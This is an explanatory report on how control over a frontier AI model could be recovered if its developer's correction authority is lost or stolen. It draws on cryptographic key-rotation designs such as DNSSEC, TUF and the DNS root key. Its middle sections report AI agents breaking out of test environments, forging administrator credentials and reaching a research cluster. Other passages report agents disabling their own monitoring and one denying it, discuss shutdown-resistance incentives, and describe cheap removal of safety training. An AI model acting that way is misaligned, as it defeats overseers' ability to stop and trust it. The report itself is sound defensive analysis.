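# Recovering control of an AI model when its only correction authority is compromised

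## What correction authority over an AI model consists of, and how it can fail

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The company that trains such a model usually also runs it, monitors it, and fixes it when it behaves badly. Correction authority is the practical power to halt, modify, retrain or roll back a model. The term also refers to whoever holds that power, which at present is nearly always the developer alone. The developer's collapse may therefore leave nobody able to correct the model, and an intruder who takes over the developer's systems may gain the power to change it.

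Security engineers face a similar problem. The internet's naming system and most software updates depend on a few secret keys, and the people who run these systems plan for the loss or theft of a key. Their methods suggest what a backup correction path for an AI model might look like. Such a path is an arrangement made in advance that lets another party halt or restore the model, or replace its correction authority.

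### The levers

A developer acts on its model through the weights, training pipeline, serving systems, written instructions to the model, monitoring, and staff credentials.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds. Anyone who can rewrite them can change almost anything about the model, often cheaply. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments on this. In one, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an early model whose weights Meta had published, for under $200 of computing. In another, about a hundred training examples were enough to undo safety training.

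The training pipeline produces new weights using data, code and reward signals that indicate which answers are better. The pipeline is powerful but slow. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to the GPT-4o model in about a year, each with new training. The last, in April 2025, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this signal made the model flatter its users, and OpenAI's pre-launch tests missed the problem.

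The repair shows how quickly two other means of correction work. By the Sunday after the launch, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the text a developer places ahead of every conversation. This removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. A behaviour specification, the developer's written account of how its models should act, works more slowly than a prompt because it takes effect largely through training and testing.

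Serving systems are the computers and software that run the weights and answer requests. Switching them off is the crudest way for a developer to control a model. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Anthropic switched off its two newest models late on Friday, 12 June 2026, after receiving an order from the US Commerce Department that day. According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026), the order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, including those on Anthropic's own staff, but the company cut off every customer to ensure it complied. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's notice of 30 June that the government had lifted the controls and that access would start to return the next day. A government can already force a halt within hours, though in this case it needed a developer that was still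 able to carry out the order.

Monitoring doesn't change the model, but people rely on it to decide when to use the other levers. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated detectors meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of surfacing worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to determine whether the alarm is false, and if they can't show that it is, they are expected to pause the activity. The last lever is staff credentials, the logins and access rights needed to use all the others. Credentials work as fast as the lever they give access to, and a person with enough of them holds the whole correction authority.

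### Corrigibility, and whose correction

The levers are of limited use against a model that works to defeat them. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. Such a system must at least tolerate its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help, and it must not manipulate or deceive them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds. But nearly any goal gives an AI system a reason to resist correction, because an agent that maximises some quantity will usually get more of it if nobody switches the agent off or changes its goal.

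Soares and colleagues studied a small case of the problem. An agent acts, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. A normal utility function U<sub>N</sub> scores it if the button stays up, and a second function U<sub>S</sub>, which rewards shutting down, scores it if the button goes down. If the shutdown reward is too low, the agent gains by preventing the press; if it is too high, the agent gains by provoking one. A natural repair adds to the shutdown score a correction that depends on the first action a<sub>1</sub>:

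f(a<sub>1</sub>) = E[U<sub>N</sub> | not pressed; a<sub>1</sub>] − E[U<sub>S</sub> | pressed; a<sub>1</sub>]

The agent now expects the same utility whether or not the button is pressed, so it has no incentive to change the odds of a press. But it also has no incentive to make sure that the machines it builds obey shutdown commands, and it can even gain by pressing its own button. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and 0 on tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5, but building an arm that presses the button on tails has a value of 10, because the formula counts only the cases in which the button isn't pressed. Soares and colleagues left the problem open.

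Their set-up also has no variable for who presses the button. It assumes the programmers do, and the agent would observe the same thing if a thief pressed it. Later work makes the dependence on who holds this authority explicit. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, propose models whose overriding aim is to empower designated human principals to guide and correct them. They accept that this requires qualified principals, audits, and technical limits that hold whatever the principal commands. But they suggest keeping a model's understanding of its principal in places such as a prompt, the weights and an external memory, and whoever seizes the correction authority could rewrite any of these.

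A model might in principle decline to act for an overseer who looks illegitimate, but it would first have to know who was giving the instructions. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, report that current language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text they read. Corrigibility therefore governs how a model responds to correction, and people must decide who may correct it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, raise this issue with Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which forbids its models to resist shutdown. They call this the right rule for the machine but ask who has the power to shut the models down. They distinguish technical control, the ability to stop a system, from institutional control, which requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should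 be stopped.

### Signatures and root keys

Cryptography offers a well-developed way to decide whose orders count. A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one secret and one public. The holder of the secret key uses it to compute a signature for a file. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but producing a new signature without the secret key is infeasible.

Suppose a phone installs updates from its maker. The maker keeps a root key in a safe. This is the secret key from which every other key in the system derives its validity. At the factory, the maker stores the matching public key in every phone as the trust anchor. The maker uses the root key to sign a short list of the keys its engineers use day to day, and an engineer signs each update with one of those keys. The phone is the relying party, meaning the person, device or program that decides whose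 signature or order to accept. It checks the list against its trust anchor and the update against the list, and installs the update only if both checks succeed.

If the safe burns down and there is no other copy, the phones keep working, but the maker can no longer name new engineers' keys. A thief who copies the root key can name keys too, and the phones will install whatever those keys sign. The Update Framework's *Security*, which sets out the principles of a widely known design for software updates, assumes that keys will be stolen. It calls for replacing keys quickly and for revocation, which means telling relying parties to stop accepting a key or an authority. It also calls for trust that expires unless renewed, and for a threshold, a rule that a set number of holders out of a larger group must act together. Engineers call replacing one key with another rotation or rollover, whether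 on schedule or in an emergency. Some systems prepare for it with a standby key, which relying parties already trust but which is not in daily use, or a contingency key, which may be used only to replace the root key and itself.

### Loss, compromise and misuse

Loss means that neither the rightful holder nor anyone else can use the authority any longer. A fire that destroyed every copy of the weights and the training systems would cause this, and a bankruptcy might. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimated that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would make most frontier AI startups insolvent. Its company valuations are badly out of date for the largest firms, but smaller developers remain exposed. In the available example, the parent of Builder.ai, an AI company well short of the frontier, went into Chapter 7 bankruptcy, the American liquidation procedure. The law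 firm Baker Donelson warns that in such cases model weights may be hard to classify as property and impossible to transfer without consent or regulatory clearance. Meanwhile, copies of a model could keep running for customers after the last person able to retrain it had left.

Correction authority is compromised when someone who should not have it can use it, whether or not the rightful holder still can. The intruder can be an AI model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how AI agents, models that carry out tasks step by step with software tools, broke out of their test environments that summer. By 8 July OpenAI had revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the package server they had exploited, but that day they regained internet access through the same server. On 13 July they obtained the server's signing key and forged administrator credentials,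 and by 19 July they had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI then began stopping the evaluation runs. As part of its response, it also quarantined the weights of the model chiefly responsible.

This was literally a stolen signing key, but the agents held only part of the correction authority. OpenAI's account does not describe them changing any model's weights, and OpenAI could still stop them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported a smaller case that followed in the autumn, in which agents weakened internal safety monitoring during their tasks and one then denied it. On theft by people, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

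An insider can misuse correction authority without having to break in. In 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said an employee had changed Grok's instructions at 3:15 on a Wednesday morning, circumventing code review (Newsday, 2025). It said another employee had altered the instructions three months earlier without asking anyone. After the second episode, xAI promised to publish the prompts and to stop staff from changing them without review. Both accounts come from xAI and assume that its leadership disapproved of the changes. A review that answers to the leadership would do little against a change the leadership wanted.

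These failures need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. The remedy for loss is a second holder with a usable copy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that the developer of Kimi K3, a large model with public weights, recommends 64 or more specialised chips to run it, so stored weights are no fallback without the hardware. A second copy of the same credentials is useless against compromise, because the thief has them too. The defenders have to revoke the credentials, coordinate out-of-band (through a channel that does not depend on the compromised system), and return to a known-good checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights that there is reason to believe predates any tampering. Revocation comes late against an insider, whose credentials were valid when the damage happened. The main protection against insiders is a threshold, which requires several people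 to authorise an action. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that Anthropic's security practices require this for access to the systems on which it develops and deploys frontier models. Such rules are harder to follow in an emergency, so organisations also keep break-glass access, which bypasses normal controls and should be rare, visible and reviewed.

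Protecting a correction authority against loss can make it easier to steal, and protecting it against theft can make it easier to lose. Suppose that each of three custodians has a 1 in 100 chance of losing a key in a given year, and a separate 1 in 100 chance of letting a thief copy it. If any custodian can act alone, the chance of losing the authority altogether is one in a million, but the chance that a thief gains it is about 3 in 100. If all three must act together, the chance of loss is about 3 in 100 and the chance of theft is one in a million. If any two are enough, each chance is about 3 in 10,000. These figures assume that the custodians fail independently. That assumption does not hold for three employees of one developer, because the developer's bankruptcy, a breach of its login system or an order from its chief executive could affect all three at once.

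### Where the comparison with keys breaks down

The comparison fits the structure of the problem much better than it fits the model itself. In both cases, a small amount of access at the top controls everything below it, the holder can lose that access or have it stolen, and a successor needs some standing that the relying parties recognised beforehand.

A Domain Name System (DNS) resolver is a server that looks up the network address behind a name such as example.org. A resolver that validates signatures holds a trust anchor and rejects an answer whose signature fails. A model generally makes no such check. Its weights are a file, and if somebody overwrites the file, a different model runs the next time a computer loads it. Any checking therefore has to happen outside the model. The serving software can refuse to load weights that lack a valid signature, and the cloud provider decides whose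 account may start or stop the machines. Hardware could also do some of the checking, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes research on hardware-enforced protection for weights. These are the relying parties of a frontier model, and they would have to recognise a successor to the developer.

Stealing a model's weights also differs from stealing a key. A revoked key is useless with any relying party that knows of the revocation. Stolen weights keep working on the thief's own machines, where no relying party can reject them, so *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats their theft as removing the model from the developer's control. The developer keeps its authority over the original but has none over the copy. The practical obstacle for the thief is hardware. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an open letter observing that people ordinarily use models of this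 size through cloud or specialised providers even when the weights are public, and those providers can verify customers and keep logs.

A new key is as good as the old one because a key has no content beyond its secrecy. But an intruder with an hour's access to the training pipeline may change the model itself, and replacing every password in the company would not undo that change. Recovering the authority and recovering the model are therefore separate tasks.

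The last difficulty is that the developer of a frontier model usually controls the relying party, which is the software that checks and serves the weights. An administrator there may be able to change both the weights and the program that checks them. A phone, by contrast, belongs to its owner, and a thief at the manufacturer cannot alter it without a signature that it accepts. For the check to still work when the developer is compromised, part of it has to run on systems that the developer's administrators cannot alter. The cloud provider's systems and the hardware are the obvious candidates.

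## Replacing a root key, and why it takes a second authority

An owner who discovers that a thief has copied the root key will want to send every relying party a signed message that withdraws the old key and names a new one. If the relying parties trust only the old key, the owner has to sign the message with it. The thief can use the same key to sign a similar message naming a different successor, and both messages will pass a signature check.

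The Linux distribution Fedora was in roughly this position in August 2008. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) recounts how an intruder broke into the server where Fedora signed its software. A passphrase protected the signing key, but staff typed the passphrase on that server, where the intruder could have recorded it. Fedora then sent its users a new key in a package signed with the old one, but an intruder who had the old key could have sent out a package just like it.

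Around the same time, an intruder at Red Hat, another Linux distributor, got its signing system to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, without obtaining the key. Red Hat believed the key was safe because extracting it from its hardware required physical access, but the company had no secure way to revoke its users' trust in the malicious versions. Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to holding the key, since an updater on a user's machine would accept the files either way. By the same reasoning, an intruder who could make an AI developer's release system approve altered weights would not need to steal any keys.

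Closer checking doesn't help if the thief has copied everything there is to check. *Contextual Chain* (2026), which proposes a way for devices with patchy connections to prove their identity over time, acknowledges that a clone that has the original's complete internal state and receives the same inputs from then on behaves identically. To tell the owner from the thief, a relying party needs evidence that the thief can't produce, usually a signature from a second key kept somewhere the thief hasn't reached.

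### Two keys, one of them stolen

The internet standard RFC 5011, *Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (StJohns, 2007), covers the two-key case. It describes how DNS resolvers can replace their trust anchors without human help. The operator of a zone, which is one part of the naming system, publishes a signed list of its public keys. If a resolver already trusts one of the keys and finds that key's signature on the list, it can learn the others from the list.

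Suppose a resolver trusts keys A and B, and a thief copies B. The thief can publish a list that omits A and sign it with B. That alone would lock the owner out if omitting a key cancelled it. StJohns therefore requires a revocation to mark the key on the list and carry a signature made with that same key. The thief can revoke B, which gains them little, but can't revoke A. Resolvers keep trusting a key that is only missing from the list, but a valid revocation takes effect immediately and permanently.

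The thief could also add a key of their own, C, by publishing a list that includes it and signing the list with B. They could then revoke B so that the theft appears to be over. The owner and the thief would then each hold a key that resolvers accept. To prevent this, a resolver waits at least 30 days before trusting a new key and records which keys signed the first list that included it. The resolver rejects C if it receives a validly signed list without C during the wait, or if the owner revokes every key that signed that first list.

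The owner can use that time to recover by generating a new key D and publishing a list containing A, D and the revoked B, signed with both A and B. B's signature makes the revocation valid, and C's candidacy fails because only B had signed for it. A's signature keeps D a candidate through its own 30 days.

None of this works if A is the only trusted key and the thief has copied it. The owner can add D, but the thief can send out lists without D, and each one that reaches a resolver cancels the wait. The owner can't revoke A first either, because no trusted key would remain to authenticate D. Once an operator has revoked all of a zone's trusted keys, a resolver behaves as if it had never had any, and it treats the zone's data as unsigned unless a trusted key higher up in the naming system covers the zone. The thief can do all of this too, so the rules give the owner no advantage.

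StJohns's scheme allows recovery as long as at least one of the N trusted keys is safe. If the thief has all of them, every resolver needs a manual or other out-of-band update.

This holds under two conditions. First, the owner's lists must reach the resolver. StJohns acknowledges that a thief who holds one key and intercepts a resolver's traffic can hide the revocation from it. After 30 days, the resolver would accept C and then have to trust it until someone revoked it with C's private key, which only the thief has. Second, the owner must still have a copy of the stolen key. If a thief copies B and destroys the original, the owner cannot revoke B, and resolvers would go on trusting both A and B.

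### Recovery without a second key

Two parties who keep exchanging messages can sometimes recover from a full compromise without a second key. *On post-compromise security* (Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and Garratt, 2016) defined post-compromise security and gave two protocols with proofs that they achieve it. Cryptographers had previously thought that no protocol could secure communication with someone after an attacker had fully compromised them, according to Garratt's *Realistic, Strong and Provable Key Exchange Security* (2018).

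The conditions depend on what the attacker took. In a weak compromise, the attacker can use the victim's long-term secret for a while and then loses access to it. This could happen if the secret sits in a chip that the attacker can operate but not copy. In a full compromise, the attacker keeps the long-term secret, and recovery depends on a further secret that the two parties share and keep changing. If that shared secret is s, each exchange replaces it with

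s′ = H(s, r)

where r is a fresh random value that the parties create together, and H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. The protocol creates r in such a way that an eavesdropper can't work it out from the messages. An attacker who copied s and then only listened can't compute s′, and has lost access. Cremers, Medinger and Naska (2024), in *Impossibility Results for Post-Compromise Security in Real-World Communication Systems*, call this healing, and it requires the attacker to stay passive while it happens. An attacker who intervenes at that moment can impersonate one of the parties, contribute to r, and keep their access.

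Little of this helps with a root key. A phone that checks the signature on an update shares no changing secret with its maker, so there is nothing to refresh. A thief who is signing orders also isn't passive.

Cremers and colleagues also proved that no system can give its users full post-compromise security if it lets them start again after losing their recent state. This limit matters for backup arrangements generally. People lose the recent state of their messaging apps when, for example, they restore an old backup. They then have only their long-term identity to present, and a thief who has copied it can start again in the same way. The Signal messenger keeps up to 40 parallel sessions between two users, and a thief with one user's long-term secrets can open a new session even after all the existing ones have healed. Stricter session management would improve on current apps, but it can't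 remove the limit.

The same conflict would arise if an AI developer's staff could recover control of a model with the credentials they already use. The conflict would ease if recovery required credentials that nobody at the developer holds.

### A standby key

StJohns suggests that an operator keep one active key and one standby key. The standby's public half appears on the published list, so resolvers trust it after the usual wait. Since nobody needs the private half from day to day, the operator can lock it in a safe or split it among several people.

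If a thief copies the active key, the operator generates a third key, adds it to the list, marks the active key as revoked, and signs the list with both the active key and the standby. Resolvers drop the stolen key when they receive this list. The standby takes over immediately, and the third key becomes the new standby 30 days later. Resolvers have to fetch the list at least every 15 days, and more often if the zone's records or signatures expire quickly, so they normally receive a revocation within about two weeks.

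If the operator has lost the active key and nobody else has it, the standby can take over in the same way. But nobody can revoke the lost key, so it stays on the resolvers' lists of trusted keys. This does no harm unless somebody finds the key.

A thief who gets both keys defeats the arrangement, but one who gets only the standby can also do a great deal of damage, because that key has all the powers of the active one. The theft might also go unnoticed for longer, since nobody has a routine reason to open the safe.

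In practice, operators tended not to keep a standby key. Hardaker and Kumari (2017), in *Security Considerations for RFC5011 Publishers*, reported that most operators using the standard added a new key, waited, and then switched to it. They showed that an attacker with no key can disrupt this procedure.

In their example, each signature is valid for ten days. The attacker saves a copy of the old list the day before the operator adds a new key. Five days after the addition, the attacker sends the old list to a resolver. Its signature is still valid but it lacks the new key, so the resolver cancels its 30-day wait. The resolver starts counting again on day 10, when the current list gets through. The operator switches to the new key on day 36, expecting every resolver to have accepted it by then. The attacked resolver has counted only 26 days, so it rejects everything in the zone until an administrator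 repairs it by hand.

Hardaker and Kumari asked five experts on DNS signatures how long an operator should wait before switching, and all five gave answers that were too short to be safe. An operator whose standby has been on the list for months doesn't have to calculate the wait in an emergency, which is a good reason to appoint a backup authority well before anyone expects to need it.

### A contingency key

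*Trust Anchor Management Protocol (TAMP)* (Housley, Ashmore and Wallace, 2010; RFC 5934) gives the reserve key a narrower job than a standby key, which can do everything the active key can. The protocol is for devices that their owners manage remotely, such as cryptographic hardware. Each device can have one supreme trust anchor, the apex, which can hold two public keys, one operational and one contingency. The owner signs ordinary orders with the operational key. The owner can use the contingency key only to replace the apex, including both its keys, and should do so no more than once.

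The owner prepares by generating both key pairs and loading the public keys into every device, with the contingency public key encrypted. The owner keeps the contingency private key and the decryption key in reserve. In an emergency, the owner sends the devices a message containing a new apex and the decryption key, signed with the contingency private key. Each device decrypts the contingency public key, uses it to check the signature, and installs the new apex.

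The contingency public key is encrypted, and Housley and colleagues warn that disclosing the decryption key early could expose the public key. They don't say what an attacker would do with it, but the likely concern is that a reserve key may sit unused for many years, and an attacker who could see its public half could spend that time trying to compute the private half.

The emergency message also counters two things a thief might do with the operational key. Devices reject any ordinary order whose serial number isn't higher than the last one, which stops an attacker from replaying old orders. A thief could send an order with the highest possible number, and devices would then reject everything the owner later signed with that key. The emergency message always carries the number zero, and devices don't compare it with the last one. The message can also tell a device to delete every other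 trust anchor, including any the thief has planted.

According to Housley and colleagues, the owner may replace the apex after losing the operational key, or to revoke that key, change the type of signature, or hand control to another authority. The same mechanism therefore covers loss, theft and planned succession, and a backup correction path would have to cover all three.

A thief who steals the operational key and acts quickly can defeat the design, because that key can also sign an order that replaces the apex. The thief can send every device an apex with new operational and contingency keys, and the owner's contingency key will then no longer work on any of them. Housley and colleagues call the contingency key only "a potential way to recover". They could have barred the operational key from changing the contingency key, but then an owner who lost the contingency key would have no remote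 way to replace it.

For a frontier model, the equivalent danger is that the developer's administrators, and therefore anyone who steals their credentials, can remove the backup holder from the list of people whose orders the cloud provider accepts.

The contingency key can't sign software directly, but a thief who obtains its private half and the decryption key can install their own apex and then sign whatever they like. The restriction mainly prevents misuse from going unnoticed, because any use of the contingency key replaces the operational key and makes the owner's next order to that device fail.

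### A threshold, and signatures from both sides

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework in response to cases like Fedora's, dividing signing among several roles with separate keys. One of these, the timestamp role, confirms that a client has the latest list of files. Its key can be kept on a public server, because a thief who copies it can delay updates but can't forge them. To distribute malicious software, a thief needs the keys of three everyday roles at once, or those of the root role, which determines which keys are valid for every role. Operators should therefore keep the root keys offline and require a threshold of them to sign.

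Every client starts with a root file that lists the trusted keys. To replace a root key, the custodians write a new version of the file, which must be signed by a minimum number, or threshold, of the old version's keys and a threshold of the new version's keys. The Update Framework gives an example where the first version has a threshold of two and the second a threshold of three, so the second version needs two signatures from the old set and three from the new. The old signatures authorise the change, and the new ones show that the incoming custodians have working keys. A client that has been switched off for years downloads each missed version in order and checks each one the same way.

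Under this scheme, the owner can remove a stolen key even if the thief has destroyed the original, because the other custodians sign a list that leaves it out. If there are n keys and the threshold is t, the owner can recover after the theft of up to t − 1 keys or the loss of up to n − t. With five keys and a threshold of three, the owner can recover from two thefts or two losses. A thief with fewer than t keys also can't sign a valid root file, whereas in StJohns's scheme one stolen key is enough to sign for the zone until the owner revokes it.

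If the owner has lost too many keys to reach the threshold, nobody can sign the next root file. Clients accept updates until the current file expires, then stop. An attacker who controls the download server can withhold a new root file without stealing any key, and the expiry date limits how long a client can go without noticing.

A thief who obtains a full threshold of root keys can do everything the owner can. Xu (2023), in *The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction*, raised this problem on the framework's mailing list while applying the framework to vehicle software. Xu called the root key "lost" but described a theft. Suppose the cars hold version 3 of the root file. A hacker signs a version 4, and the cars accept it and install malicious software. The carmaker then issues a version 5, but the cars reject it because it isn't signed with the keys in version 4, which belong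 to the hacker. The carmaker would have to recall the cars, which Xu considered unacceptably expensive for a company with millions of them. Xu proposed erasing the root files on the cars and rebuilding the chain from version 1.

Justin Cappos, one of the framework's designers, replied that most organisations have about five root keys and require two or three of them to sign. They typically keep the keys on hardware devices in places such as safes, and use or replace them about every six months, mainly to check that none is missing. Cappos had not heard of a theft like the one Xu described.

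Cappos also pointed out a danger in going back to version 1. Owners often retire keys because they turn out to be weak or exposed, but Xu's cars would keep trusting the oldest keys forever. A fault in Debian Linux once made it generate guessable keys. If the first root keys had come from that software, anyone could have signed malicious updates for every car.

Xu's plan has another weakness. By the time the carmaker ordered the cars to erase their files, they would be running the hacker's software, which could ignore the order. The Update Framework advises owners to assume, after the theft of a full threshold of keys, that attackers have taken over the affected machines, and it describes safe recovery as nearly impossible.

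### Committing to the next key, or letting a higher key overrule

Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) is a design for digital identifiers that don't depend on a central registry. It uses a method called pre-rotation to avoid the race that weakens the contingency key. The owner starts by generating two key pairs, then uses the first, K<sub>1</sub>, and publishes only the hash of the second public key, H(K<sub>2</sub>). To change keys, the owner reveals K<sub>2</sub>, signs the change with its private half, and in the same message commits to a third key by publishing H(K<sub>3</sub>). Anyone can hash K<sub>2</sub> and check that the result matches the earlier commitment.

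A thief who copies K<sub>1</sub> can sign ordinary statements until the owner changes keys. The thief can't name a successor key, because the owner committed to K<sub>2</sub> before the theft and that commitment can't be changed with K<sub>1</sub>. The hash also hides the next public key until the owner needs it, much as encryption hides the contingency key.

The method fails if a thief gets the private half of K<sub>2</sub>, whether or not they have K<sub>1</sub>. It also fails if the owner loses K<sub>2</sub>, because they can still use K<sub>1</sub> but can never replace it. Someone with the right keys could also show different people different histories of the same identifier. KERI relies on independent witnesses to keep copies of the record and expose this.

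Another approach is to let the holder of a less trusted key make changes that the holder of a more trusted key can undo for a limited time. Most accounts on AT Protocol, the system behind the social network Bluesky, work this way. PLC Directory's *did:plc Method Specification* (2025) gives each account one to five ranked rotation keys. The holder of any of these keys can change the account's record, including the list of keys. For 72 hours afterwards, the holder of a higher-ranked key can cancel the change by signing a new one that starts from the last good version. A central directory checks the signatures, timestamps the changes, and keeps a public log.

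Suppose a user's own key ranks first and the hosting company's key ranks second. At noon on Monday, a thief uses the company's key to remove the user's key from the list. The user has until noon on Thursday to cancel the change. After that, the directory will refuse anything the user signs, because their key is no longer on the list.

AT Protocol's *account recovery* guide says that the host holds an account's only rotation key by default, so a user who wants this protection has to add a higher-ranked key beforehand. The guide also tells users to back up their data, because the key lets them reclaim their identity but doesn't restore their posts.

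A thief can defeat the override by going unnoticed for three days or by stealing the highest-ranked key, which no other key can overrule. The directory is also a weak point. Its operator can't forge a signature, but can refuse valid changes or present the wrong version when the record splits in two. Because the log is public, outsiders could spot some of this, but they couldn't correct it.

### How the designs compare

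In the table, the main key is the one in everyday use, or for the threshold design, the set of root keys.

| Design | If the owner loses the main key | If a thief copies the main key | Speed | Power of the extra authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby key | The standby takes over, but nobody can revoke the lost key | The owner can revoke it if they still have a copy | The standby works at once; news of a revocation can take up to 15 days; a new standby takes 30 | Equal to the main key |
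| Contingency key | The owner installs a new apex | The owner installs a new apex, unless the thief does so first | As soon as one message reaches the device | Can only replace the apex, but this leads to full control |
| Threshold of root keys | Recovery works while at least t of n keys remain | Recovery works while the thief has fewer than t keys | As long as it takes to gather the custodians and for clients to check for updates | Nothing for one custodian; full control for t together |
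| Committed next key | The next key takes over | The next key takes over, and the thief can't prevent it | When relying parties next read the record | Can name a successor, which leads to full control |
| Ranked override | Another listed key can replace it | A higher-ranked key can cancel the thief's changes | Works at once, but only within 72 hours of the change | The highest key can overrule all the others |

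In all five designs, the owner has to appoint the extra authority before the emergency, and that authority can eventually take full control. A frontier model may allow a weaker backup authority, one that can only halt the model. For a zone, a power only to revoke keys would be of little use, because users lose the protection of signatures if the operator revokes the zone's only key without replacing it. Halting a model causes inconvenience, sometimes serious, but a halted model can't act on a thief's instructions. A backup holder who could only halt the model would be useful, and would be less dangerous if corrupted than one who could also retrain it.

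### Where the chain of backups ends

Any of these extra authorities can also fail, and the owner can respond by adding another. StJohns requires resolvers to handle at least five trusted keys per zone, and PLC Directory allows up to five per account. More keys make it harder for a thief to collect all of them, but if one does, no signature can distinguish the owner from the thief.

Recovery then depends on the relying parties, as the initial trust did. *Trust Anchor Management Requirements* (Reddy and Wallace, 2010) makes clear that somebody has to establish at least one trusted authority when setting up a device. People often check that authority's key out-of-band, by comparing its fingerprint with one from an authoritative source. A signature can't replace this step, because the device doesn't yet trust anyone's signature. After a total compromise, people have to repeat the step, removing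 the old trust anchor and installing a new one by hand. The key's former owner can ask the relying parties to do this but can't compel them. In StJohns's scheme, accepting a zone's keys is "wholly the decision of the resolver owner".

This takes a lot of work when there are many relying parties. Reddy and Wallace therefore require any system for managing trust anchors to allow recovery from the loss or theft of a key, even the manager's own, without setting up every device again. *Quantum-Resistant Networks* (2026) describes a similar burden in networks that distribute keys from a central point. If a thief obtains the master key, the operator has to reissue every key that depends on it, and users often have to enrol again. The review favours splitting the master key among several servers that periodically replace their shares. A thief then has to collect enough shares between one replacement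 and the next, because old shares don't combine with new ones.

A reset by hand can fail too. The people doing it need a source for the new key that the thief doesn't control. The device also has to obey them, and Xu's infected cars might not. The thief can also pose as the owner and ask for a reset. Sometimes control is lost without a thief. Reddy and Wallace describe a manager who delegates all their powers by mistake. The delegate then removes the manager, and someone may have to set up every affected device again.

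A frontier model that runs only in data centres has far fewer relying parties than a carmaker. If the developer lost control, staff at a few cloud providers could change whose orders their systems accept, which would be much cheaper than recalling millions of cars. But anyone who could persuade those few people would gain control of the model. The providers would need to know in advance who may ask for such a change and how to verify the request without relying on the developer's systems.

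## How the DNS root key would be recovered

Every DNS resolver that validates signatures relies on one root key. The people who manage that key have published what they would do if it were stolen or lost. They have also carried out two planned replacements, in October 2018 and October 2026, which give some idea of how an emergency replacement would go.

### What the key signs, and who can use it

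The root zone, the top level of the DNS, lists the servers for .org, .jp and every other ending, along with a hash of the public key for each ending that uses signatures. To check the address of example.org, a resolver starts at the root, uses the hash there to check the key for .org, and then uses .org's records to check the key for example.org.

Two organisations sign the root zone. Verisign, an American company, signs the zone itself with a key that it replaces every quarter. The root key, which engineers call the key-signing key (KSK), signs only the short list of valid keys, including Verisign's. Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, holds the root key. PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) bars anyone who helps control one of these keys from helping control the other.

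PTI normally uses the root key four times a year, at a ceremony. The participants sign a key list for each ten-day slot of the coming quarter, usually nine lists. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so consecutive signatures overlap. Verisign can then run the zone for the whole quarter while the root key stays locked away. PTI must hold the ceremony at least 33 days before the quarter starts, so Verisign still has at least 33 days of signatures left whenever PTI next needs the key.

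The key sits inside hardware security modules, devices that sign with a key but never release it unencrypted. PTI keeps them in at least two secure facilities. Signing takes seven people. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room, two safe controllers open the safes, and three of seven crypto officers provide the credentials that activate the module. The officers must come from outside PTI, ICANN and Verisign, a rule that IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) repeats. (IANA is the name for the set of functions that PTI performs.)

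Each crypto officer has a metal key to a safe deposit box inside the facility. The box holds the officer's credential in a tamper-evident bag, so the officer doesn't take any secret home. Officers are also witnesses. According to *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, they give feedback during a ceremony and attest to the wider internet community about how PTI conducted it.

If the hardware fails, seven recovery key share holders can help restore the root key from its encrypted backups. They are also outsiders, and each keeps part of the secret that decrypts the backups. They store these parts themselves, in different places. Any five of them can rebuild the secret, but PTI keeps the backups, so neither PTI nor the share holders can restore the key alone.

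The lower threshold suits signing, which PTI does every quarter, because the work can go ahead with up to four of the seven officers missing. The higher threshold suits restoring a backup because a conspirator would have to corrupt five share holders instead of three, though PTI can't restore the backup if more than two are missing.

PTI puts the chance of finding a large enough group of colluders below one in a million, assuming that 5% of the people in trusted roles are dishonest. A rough calculation for the signing route supports this. Suppose there is one administrator, one witness, two possible controllers for each of the two sets of safes, and seven officers. The chance that enough of them are dishonest is

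0.05 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.95<sup>2</sup>)<sup>2</sup> × P(at least 3 of 7 officers) ≈ 0.0025 × 0.0095 × 0.0038 ≈ 9 × 10<sup>−8</sup>

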